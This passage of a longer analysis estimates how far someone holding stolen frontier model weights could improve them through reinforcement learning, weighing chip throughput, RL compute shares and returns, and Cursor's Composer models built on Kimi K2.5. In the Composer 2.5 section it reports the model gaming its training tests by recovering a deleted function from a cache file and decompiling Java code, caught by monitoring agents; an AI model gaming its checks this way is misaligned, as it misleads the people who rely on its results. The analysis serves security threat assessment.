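The same experiments suggest that three times is optimistic for a cluster of H20s alone. Yan and colleagues also timed clusters of equal cost. On average, the H800 cluster took 1.39 times as long as a mixture of both chips, and the H20 cluster took 2.62 times as long. After adjusting for price, an H20 was a little over five times slower than an H800, which would stretch the reference run to about ten months. The researchers found that training scaled poorly across many slow chips, and that even five H20s could not match one H800 at training.

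The H20's advantage in generation also depends on the task. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about as much in total. On mathematics problems with few turns and long answers, the H20s finished in 49 to 79% of the H800s' time. On a game with 20 to 100 turns, the H800s finished in as little as 53% of the H20s' time. Each turn adds new input tokens, which a model can process in parallel, so tasks with many turns depend on computing speed as well as memory.

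These results imply that replacing the 15,000 H100s used for generation would take between 22,000 and 36,000 H20s for the mathematics problems, and up to 85,000 for the game. The mathematics figures are well above the 15,700 from Yan and colleagues. Yan and colleagues list only 2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth for their H800s, so they may have compared the H20 with a weaker version of the chip, which could partly explain the difference.

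This weakens the case for the H20 on the tasks a thief would most like to use it for. Gao and colleagues class software repair, which takes 30 to 50 turns per task, as input-heavy work like the game. The thief could send long mathematical reasoning to the H20s and software tasks to faster chips, as their system does. Alibaba used that system for a week to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 chips.

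Other chips could contribute too. Li and colleagues combined H800s with cheaper A910X and BI-V150 accelerators and moved unfinished rollouts between them, so that the chips with the fastest memory handled the longest rollouts. This raised generation speed by up to 48% over the best existing method. Their main measurements used an 8-billion-parameter model, which fits on a single chip. One copy of the reference model in 16-bit form would fill 125 BI-V150s, and passing data among that many chips would cancel much of the speedup.

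### Old weights and numerical mismatch

The training chips keep changing the weights while a rollout is in progress. If each step in the reference case uses 512 tasks, the 58-day run has about 10,000 steps, or one every eight minutes. At 50 tokens a second, a rollout of 50,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes, so the weights would change twice before it finished. A rollout four times as long would span eight updates. On slower chips, a rollout would span more updates.

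Old rollouts are less useful because they show how an earlier version of the model behaved, and too many of them can make training unstable. Gao and colleagues discarded any rollout that began too many versions ago, and found that a limit of one version balanced speed and stability well. DeepSeek ignores failed rollouts that have become too unlikely under the current weights. Reflection AI and Cursor update the weights on the generating chips mid-rollout, so that later tokens come from a more recent version. Beam's training remained stable although its tokens were on average five versions old, which suggests that a thief could tolerate some delay from slow chips and distant clusters.

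The generating and training software also calculate slightly different probabilities from identical weights, because they round numbers and order their operations differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to a different sub-network. DeepSeek, Cursor and Reflection AI all record which sub-networks each token used during generation and use the same ones in training. DeepSeek calls this crucial for stability.

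Some mismatch remains between the probabilities used in generation and those used in training. Reflection AI found that just after a restart, when the rollouts came from the current weights, this gap was about 40% as large as the typical gap during the run. This suggests that a substantial part of the gap comes from numerical differences rather than old weights.

These differences could be harder to control with chips from several makers. Cursor, using only Nvidia's chips, found that a faster but less exact form of division in its 4-bit calculations made training break down after roughly a hundred steps. The throughput comparison by Yan and colleagues covered only 30 steps, too few to reveal such a failure.

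## The growing share of reinforcement learning and what more of it buys

Developers used little reinforcement learning (RL) until late 2024. Before then, most large language models took about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That changed with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which learned through RL to work through a problem at length before answering. RL compute has since grown much faster than pre-training compute. A newer stolen model has therefore already been through more RL, and improving it further with RL takes more chips.

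### Disclosed, estimated and inferred shares

Developers rarely publish how much compute their RL takes. DeepSeek has disclosed a rough post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the chip-hours for an earlier model, R1-Zero. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compares those chip-hours with R1-Zero's pre-training. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied, reports that Cursor said post-training for its Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training the base model.

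Other figures are outside estimates from Epoch AI or from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. The figure for xAI's Grok 4 comes from a bar chart in the company's launch video. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord interprets the chart as showing that RL had caught up with pre-training.

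| Model | Compute relative to pre-training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model before late 2024 | about 1%, all post-training | estimated by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75%, RL only | disclosed chip-hours, compared by Khatri and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20%, RL only | estimated by Epoch AI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | under 5%, all post-training | estimated by Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 | about 100%, RL only | inferred by Ord from xAI's chart |
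| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10%, all post-training | disclosed by DeepSeek |
| Qwen models, early 2026 | about 5%, all post-training | estimated by Kourabi and Patel |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100%, all post-training | Cursor's statement, relayed by Digital Applied |

The table has no row for o1 because OpenAI removed the absolute numbers from its charts. Epoch AI uses DeepSeek-R1 as a rough guide to o1, since the two models had similar scores. OpenAI disclosed that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, a figure that almost certainly refers to RL alone. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

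The two DeepSeek figures for early 2025 are hard to reconcile. R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 H800-hours. Even at full 16-bit speed, the chips could supply only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, while Epoch AI's estimate for R1's RL is 6 × 10²³. Either R1 had far more RL than R1-Zero, or the estimate is too high. At a more realistic 10% utilization, R1-Zero's RL would come to about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.2% of Epoch AI's figure of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training the base model. As a share of base-model training, the same run would be about three times larger if measured in chip-hours.

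The distinction between chip time and FLOP matters most for Grok 4, because xAI's chart has no clear unit. Epoch AI estimates that the model took 246 million H100-hours in total, based partly on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3. If half of those hours went to RL at 10% utilization, RL used about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 1.3 × 10²⁶ for pre-training at 30%. RL would then have used only a third as many FLOP as pre-training, despite taking equal chip time. The increase in RL compute is better documented. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

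The shares also depend on what counts as post-training and what it is compared with. DeepSeek's budget covers RL for separate specialist models in six fields, training on their outputs, and a final round of RL on the combined model. RL's share varies even more among small developers who start from someone else's weights. It was 1.4% of the chip-hours that Gnani recorded for its Indian-language model. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), it was 84%, with 1,697 chip-hours for RL and 327 for the other training stages. Including failed attempts, RL took 2,472 chip-hours.

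In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that if RL kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the frontier of total training compute "perhaps within a year" and then slow to about fourfold growth a year. xAI seems to have reached that point within months, if its chart means what it appears to. The evidence for other companies is mixed. In November 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close. Two months later, Kourabi and Patel still thought Google's post-training compute was small relative to other leading developers'. Digital Applied claims in a headline that post-training is overtaking pre-training at frontier labs, but its only direct comparison is for Composer, which doesn't show how companies that pre-train the largest models divide their compute.

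### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

OpenAI launched o1 with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. One plots accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute, which grows with the length of the model's reasoning before it answers. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same amount. The points lie close to straight lines, which means that every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. The increase needed for a given gain is therefore:

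*Increase in compute = 10^(points wanted ÷ points per tenfold increase)*

On the inference chart, 100 times more compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. On the RL chart, the same increase in compute raises accuracy from about 33% to 66%, which Ord treats as half the slope, or 15 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL takes 10,000 times more compute, compared with 100 times more through inference. For smaller gains, ten times more RL compute raises accuracy about as much as three times more inference compute.

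A later OpenAI chart, which covers o1 and then o3, supports the estimate. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 15.5 points per increase. Ord also finds that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same accuracy, as he would expect from ten times more RL. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on programming and science tests, but this is weaker support because Ord has to assume that GPT-5 had ten times more RL than o3.

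Poor returns from RL mattered little while it was a small share of training compute. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, raising it tenfold increases the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, or by 9%. If it starts at 10%, the total rises from 1.1 to 2, or by 82%. If the two start equal, the total rises from 2 to 11, which is Ord's figure of 5.5 times. After that, each further tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute nearly tenfold.

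Ord also compares RL with pre-training. Each of the jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two older studies suggest that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, which is three tenfold increases. Ord doubles this to six for RL, which gives a million times more RL compute. This estimate combines three rough ratios from different systems, one of which learned board games, so it is much less certain than the 10,000-fold figure.

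He gives a reason for the poor returns in an earlier essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In pre-training, the model gets a correct answer to learn from at every token. In RL with a pass-or-fail score, it gets at most one bit of information per rollout. A rollout at the edge of a frontier model's ability may run to a million tokens. At that length, 10²⁵ FLOP on the reference model is enough for 4.2 trillion tokens but only about 4.2 million rollouts, whose scores would fit in about half a megabyte. This helps explain the shallow slope but doesn't determine it, because one bit about which approach succeeds at a hard task may be more useful than many bits about the next word of a web page.

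### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference is often cheaper than more RL for tasks that a model can already solve with enough thinking. It doubts the 10,000-fold estimate, because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord does reproduce a later version of the o1 chart with relative numbers, which confirms that both compute axes cover about a factor of 100. But the estimate is still very sensitive to the slope. Taken literally, a rise from 33% to 66% over that range is 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, and at that rate the 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times more compute instead of 10,000.

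Better algorithms could make a much bigger difference. Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same gain, so a 10,000-fold increase would become a 100-fold one. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, and OpenAI may have made similar improvements already. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient early on, when it was a small part of the training cost, and has probably made it considerably more efficient since.

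Inference has become more efficient too. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models.

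*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) provides further evidence that the method matters. It compares the usual order of training, in which RL follows next-token training on selected data, with a version that mixes the two. Mixing gave the best accuracy on tests of generalization for almost every compute budget. A thief could adopt published methods like this without stealing anything more, but if the developer adopted them before the theft, the stolen model already has the benefit.

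### A curve with a ceiling

A straight line on Ord's kind of chart cannot continue forever, because accuracy stops at 100%. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve instead, in a study that took more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they measured its accuracy on another 1,000 problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. Their formula is:

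*Accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)*

R₀ is the accuracy before RL, and C is the RL compute used so far. A is the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, so a lower value means faster progress. B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

For their preferred method, ScaleRL, they report a B of about 2 in one comparison. At that value, the model achieves 20% of its possible gain at half of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. Most of the gain therefore comes within a small range of compute, and ten times more beyond that range adds almost nothing.

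The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, extended the run to 100,000, and found that accuracy stayed close to the forecast. For Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours also predicted the results well up to 45,000. These forecasts extend training by factors of two and roughly three, a much easier test than Ord's four tenfold increases. The runs are also small by frontier standards, since a cluster of 20,000 such chips would supply 100,000 chip-hours in five hours.

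Some choices raised the ceiling, while others mainly changed how fast the model approached it. Calculating the final layer's output in 32-bit arithmetic raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one experiment. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so a developer who compares methods in short runs can pick the wrong one. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the smaller model and surpassed the smaller model's accuracy using one-sixth of the RL compute.

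The last result favours the thief, who starts with a very large model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report results that also favour the thief. They pre-trained small models on records of human chess games and then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. The better a model predicted moves after pre-training, the better it did after a given amount of RL. Models with more pre-training also improved faster during RL. They found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on mathematics.

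They also calculated that the best share of a fixed budget to spend on RL rose from about 20% for models of 50 million parameters to 28% for models of 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) instead uses a theoretical model that includes supervised fine-tuning, and finds that the best share for RL rises at first and then falls as the budget grows. Neither result comes from anything close to a frontier model, so extending either trend to a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP would be guesswork. A thief also faces a different choice from the developer, because the pre-training is already done and the thief only has to decide how to use additional compute.

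All these ceilings apply to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. New kinds of task have their own curves. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on both mathematics and programming, and the curves for the two subjects rose in parallel. They did not test whether training on one set of tasks raises the ceiling on unrelated ones. A next-generation model would need that kind of improvement.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

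Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. The usual test compares two measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

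A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. RL that raises its pass@1 to 60% makes it far more useful, yet pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. If RL created new abilities, pass@k should rise even for large k, because the model would solve problems it previously failed on every attempt.

Shen and colleagues summarize the main experiments on whether RL teaches models new skills or strengthens existing ones. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the original models matched or beat the RL-trained versions when given many attempts at each problem. They concluded that RL mainly strengthens reasoning the model already tends to use. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that RL could combine skills from pre-training into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) found evidence for both views, as the model made a sudden breakthrough on some problems and failed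 completely on others.

Differences in training length may explain part of the disagreement. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, an experiment that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL for 16,000 chip-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Its developers reported that the trained model used solution strategies beyond those of the starting model. A small model has more left to learn than a frontier model, though, so the same training might produce fewer new strategies in a stolen frontier model.

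Researchers can study the effects of RL more closely in chess because they can check every move. Shen and colleagues found that RL steadily raised pass@1 on puzzles. For their larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, while more pre-training could raise it. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

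A model that plays a move with a probability just under 5% has a better than even chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts. Making such a move more likely is therefore weak evidence of a new ability, especially as the models still struggled with continuations longer than five moves. They learned to consider more options at each point and to choose better among them, but not to look further ahead.

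The choice of tasks also affects the result. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes training on problems at the edge of what a model can do. After 500 steps, its method reached 72.6% on hard problems and 20.7% on extra-hard ones, while no standard method exceeded 5.5% on either. Neither longer answers nor extra running time explained the difference. Standard RL may therefore seem to improve only reliability because it spends too much time on the wrong problems. But a model that fails at a problem after standard training might still solve it given enough attempts, so these scores alone don't settle the dispute.

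Epoch AI believes that scaling RL has let models do some tasks that no amount of inference made possible before, including many in the software tests of the research organisation METR. It agrees with Ord that this is largely because RL teaches models to make productive use of longer outputs. A model can become reliable enough for longer tasks without learning any new kind of step. On a task with 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes without an error in 37% of attempts. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, that rises to 90%.

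Whether RL is worth the compute to a thief depends on what it improves. If it mainly improves reliability, the thief can get some of the benefit without it by generating many answers and keeping one that passes an automatic check. This works for software with good tests or proofs that a program can verify, but not for a long report that only an expert could judge or for actions that the thief cannot repeat.

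### What is left for the thief

OpenAI's models are the best precedent for improving a fixed base through RL. Kourabi and Patel write that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from post-training alone. If they are right, someone who had stolen GPT-4o in 2024 would have had the starting point for several generations of frontier models. But OpenAI also had researchers, tasks and a large budget for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

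The early gains from reinforcement learning were unusually cheap. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the methods used for reasoning models, a model with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could match its overall performance. A thief could have benefited by stealing a heavily pre-trained model before its developer had applied the new methods. A finished reasoning model from 2026 already has these gains, so further training would have to improve on them.

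The compute needed for a given gain depends on how much RL the developer has already done. The table shows the gains from adding 10²⁵ FLOP of RL, the earlier estimate's 58-day run on the thief's cluster at 10% utilization, to different amounts of past RL. The gains assume Ord's slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, on a test where the model still scores in the middle of the range.

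| RL already in the stolen model | Total RL after 58 days | Expected gain | Time to raise the total tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (1% of pre-training) | 11 times the original | 16 points | 53 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (10%) | 2 times | 4.5 points | 1.4 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (100%) | 1.1 times | 0.6 points | 14 years |

The first row resembles an early reasoning model, the second DeepSeek-V3.2, and the third xAI's chart if the bars show FLOP. Doubling the slope, as better algorithms might, would double the gains but leave the last column unchanged. The gains are in points on a test like AIME, not on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they can't be compared with the 14 points that define a next-generation model. They do show how quickly the gain from the same two months of computing shrinks as the developer's own RL grows.

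A thief who needs only a limited number of answers could let the stolen model think longer instead. By Ord's ratio, using three times as many tokens per answer would give about the same improvement as ten times more RL. Starting from the second row, that much RL takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If generation runs at 3.3% utilization, as in the earlier estimate, the extra thinking would use less chip time than the RL for up to about 500 million questions that originally took 50,000 tokens each. This works only for problems that the model can solve with more thinking, but it might be enough for an intelligence agency with a few thousand hard problems.

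RL is more attractive to a thief in fields that the developer neglected. Epoch AI notes that much of the effort since o3 has gone into extending RL beyond mathematics and programming, and returns in those newer fields may still be high. A thief who cares about a particular industrial process or a little-used programming language could still get the large early gains from RL there, even with a model whose total RL compute matches its pre-training compute. The thief would have to build the tasks and the scoring, and would probably end up with a better specialist rather than a next-generation model.

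## Cursor's models built on Kimi K2.5

In 2026, Cursor built specialized models of this kind from Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released openly. Cursor says it used more compute on further training than the original training had used. The results were Composer 2 in March and Composer 2.5 in May, both designed to write and repair software inside Cursor's editor. This is one of the closest public examples of what a well-funded thief would attempt.

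Cursor had Moonshot's permission to use Kimi K2.5, so its case does not involve stolen weights. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described its access to the model, through Fireworks AI, as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor left the base model's name out of its launch announcement. According to Synopticon Research's *Moonshot Built the Engine. Cursor Sold the Car* (2026), a developer identified the model within a day from a model name in Cursor's data traffic. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission "a miss". Authorization does not change the compute needed, but it let Cursor rent chips and work with outside companies openly.

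### The recipe

Cursor could choose its base model, which a thief usually can't do. It compared Kimi K2.5 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5 on knowledge of programming libraries, keeping track of a file through many edits, and predicting the text of Cursor's private code. Kimi K2.5 scored highest on library knowledge, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on the other two tests. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on the company's systems. Cursor deliberately ignored agentic coding scores, since RL can change them drastically.

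Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pre-training on a mixture of mostly code. It spent most of the compute on passages of about 32,000 tokens, then ran a shorter stage with passages of up to 256,000 tokens and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. The model's error in predicting Cursor's own code fell steadily throughout.

Cursor tested whether continued pre-training was worth the compute by using a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pre-training, then put each through the same fine-tuning and an identical RL run. The copies that predicted code better also scored higher after RL. Three copies of one small model are weak evidence, but Shen and colleagues found the same relationship in chess. A thief may therefore get more from the available compute by first improving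 the model's knowledge than by putting it all into RL.

The RL tasks reflected what Cursor's customers ask for, and the model attempted them with the same tools it would have in the product. Cursor ran a separate copy of its production servers so that searches and other tools behaved realistically. When a rollout grew too long for the model's context window, the model wrote a summary and continued from it. The final score applied to the summaries as well as the work, so the model learned which details to keep.

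Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint. The model began to solve most of its training problems during RL, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as training went on. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one method in which an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests score the result. The model found ways to cheat, recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and decompiling Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these cases by using other agents to monitor the training.

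Cursor also found a way to give the model more information than one score per rollout, which addresses the weakness Ord emphasizes. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a hint listing the available tools just before the mistake. The hint changes the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens, and Cursor trains the model to assign similar probabilities without the hint. The correction applies to the mistake itself, even though the rollout may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

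### How much compute Cursor added

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final Composer 2 came from its base model, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as training the base model did.

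According to Cursor's product page, 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 "goes into additional training and RL". That share includes continued pre-training, and Cursor gives no separate figure for RL, so it cannot show that RL alone used more compute than pre-training. Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5* (2026) describes the 85% as the share of Cursor's "post-training pipeline", which is easy to mistake for RL alone.

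The published shares allow a rough estimate in FLOP. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and, according to Synopticon Research, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the usual 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (Synopticon Research multiplies by 8 instead of 6 and gets 3.8 × 10²⁴.) But according to Build Fast with AI, Cursor's chart attributes 7.5% of the compute to Kimi K2.5 and another 7.5% to its predecessor, Kimi K2. If K2.5's training continued from K2, the base model's compute would include both shares, for a total of about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

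The table uses both values. Its FLOP and time figures are all calculated from the published shares, and neither company has confirmed them. The last row keeps the same token count but replaces Kimi's 32 billion active parameters with the reference model's 300 billion.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's share of the total | about 75% | 85% |
| Compute added by Cursor | 0.9–1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.6–3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
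| Time on the thief's cluster at 10% utilization | 50–100 days | 95–190 days |
| Same tokens on the reference model | 1.3–2.6 years | 2.5–4.9 years |

Continued pre-training uses chips more efficiently than RL, so the times could be up to two-thirds shorter, depending on how Cursor divided its compute. If the shares measure chip time instead of FLOP, Cursor also added fewer operations than the table shows. However, Robinson was describing only the final model, so including experiments and failed runs would raise the estimates.

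Even under the most favourable of these assumptions, the thief's cluster would take about five months to repeat Composer 2's training on the reference model, and about ten months to repeat Composer 2.5's. The thief would have enough compute for a project of Cursor's size on a model as small as Kimi K2.5, but would struggle to repeat it on a frontier model nine times larger.

### What the extra training achieved

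Cursor compared Composer 2 with its base model on three sets of software tasks. Cursor built one set, CursorBench, from its engineers' working sessions, and the other two are public. All the scores come from Cursor's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and returns their results, except Claude Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from the official leaderboard.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
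|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 76.8 |

The gains are 25, 14 and 9 points, and the largest is on the test that most resembles the training. Part of the improvement comes from familiarity with Cursor's tools. Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, and measured against that score, the gain would be only 0.7 points. GLM-5 also scores about six points lower in Cursor's harness than in its developer's tests, while Opus 4.6 scores only two points lower. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot reports 50.8 for Kimi K2.5, so most of that gain remains.

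Outside tests suggest that Composer 2 was much better than its base at practical work, though they don't show by how much. The web-software company Vercel tests models on tasks that use Next.js, its framework for building websites. Synopticon Research reports that Composer 2 completed 76% of them and Kimi K2.5 completed 19%, and it attributes the 57-point difference to Cursor's RL. But the two models ran in different harnesses, and Cursor had also done continued pre-training, so RL may not explain the whole difference. With the framework's documentation, Composer 2 completed 95% of the tasks and Kimi K2.5 completed 52%.

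Composer 2.5 improved on all three of Cursor's tests. It scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 and slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench it scored 69.3%, 13 points behind GPT-5.5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis also placed it close to the best models, with a score of 63 on its index of coding agents, against 67 for Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at high reasoning settings, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports. Its fast version cost $0.44 per task, about a tenth as much as Opus 4.7.

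Cursor's results also bear on the dispute over whether RL creates new abilities or only makes a model more reliable. Composer 2's average score and its best score from several attempts both rose throughout the run. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. As in the chess experiments, though, greater reliability alone could raise both scores.

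### Moonshot's own successors

Moonshot kept improving Kimi while Cursor trained Composer. A July 2026 edition of Cursor's benchmark, with a revised set of tasks, compares the two lines:

| Model | CursorBench 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.6% |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, highest setting | 72.9% |

Kimi K2.6 came out in April, a month after Composer 2, and closed about three-quarters of the gap between K2.5 and Composer 2. Kimi K2.7 Code then matched Composer 2, even on Cursor's own benchmark. Someone who had waited for Moonshot's next releases would therefore have gotten much of Composer 2's improvement without doing any additional training. Cursor's training still produced gains beyond those releases, since Composer 2.5 scored more than ten points higher than either of them.

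A thief cannot count on that kind of help. The developer of a closed model does not release the weights of its next version, so the thief would have to steal those too. A model near the frontier can fall behind quickly. Composer 2.5 was within two points of the best models listed at its launch in May, but Claude Fable 5 was almost ten points ahead of it in the July table.

### How much of this a thief could repeat

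Cursor had never trained a large model from scratch, yet it turned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which was well behind the frontier at coding, into one of the best coding models available. Starting with good weights let Cursor skip pre-training, the stage it knew least about. A thief with capable engineers could likewise build on stolen weights without pre-training experience.

But Kimi K2.5 was 28 points behind GPT-5.4 on Cursor's original benchmark, so Cursor was mostly catching up with what other companies had already shown to be possible. A stolen frontier model would start close to the best existing models, so Cursor's results are weak evidence of how much its recipe could improve it.

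Cursor's tests provide even less evidence about general ability. Cursor specialized entirely in coding and published no results for Composer in medicine, law or the natural sciences. The model may have kept its abilities in those fields or lost some of them, as Gnani's model lost some of its English. A next-generation model has to improve across many kinds of task, and Cursor's tests don't show such broad improvement.

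Cursor also had advantages that a compute-restricted thief would lack. It trained Composer 2 on Nvidia's B300, a newer and faster chip than the H100s in the reference case, and spread the work over three regions. AI Insight Log's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* quotes a post by Elon Musk saying that Composer 2.5 was "partially trained on Colossus 2", the large data centre built by his AI company. Even so, Cursor said in April that limited computing capacity was holding its models back, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026).

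Cursor's customers may be harder for a thief to replace than its chips. By using the product, customers show Cursor which problems programmers actually have and whether they accept the model's solutions. Cursor uses their reactions as a score for further RL, sometimes releasing several improved versions in a day. A government could collect similar data from its own programmers, but on a much smaller scale, and a thief who needed secrecy could not offer the model to the public.

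### The larger model that followed

When it launched Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the successor to Musk's xAI, using ten times more total compute. If that means ten times the combined training compute of Composer 2.5 and its base model, the new model would take 1.9 to 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on the arithmetic above. The thief's cluster would need one to two years for that, even at pre-training utilization.

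In June, Cursor said the model would match Opus and GPT in size and handle tasks beyond coding, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. The estimate of its compute had risen to ten to twenty times that of earlier Cursor models. Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July. Cursor does not identify it in the launch post as the promised model, but the partner, timing and broader purpose all match.

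SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering software and records of how programmers work with agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the developers added more science, research papers and office work than they had used for Composer 2.5. They also had teams of agents build RL tasks that were too difficult for frontier models.

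Grok 4.5 solved 64.7% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 58.6% but behind Fable 5 at 80.4%. Forkast points out that the developers reported these figures themselves and that no independent tests were available at the time. CursorBench can't measure how much Grok 4.5 improved on Composer 2.5, because the developers accidentally trained Grok 4.5 on an earlier copy of Cursor's code, the source of some of the benchmark's tasks.

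Cursor's move to a new base is only weak evidence that Kimi K2.5 had reached its limit, because Cursor had other reasons to switch. It wanted a more general model, SpaceXAI could supply the chips, and building on a Chinese model had drawn criticism. Cursor also kept Composer 2.5 on sale and promised more models of its size.

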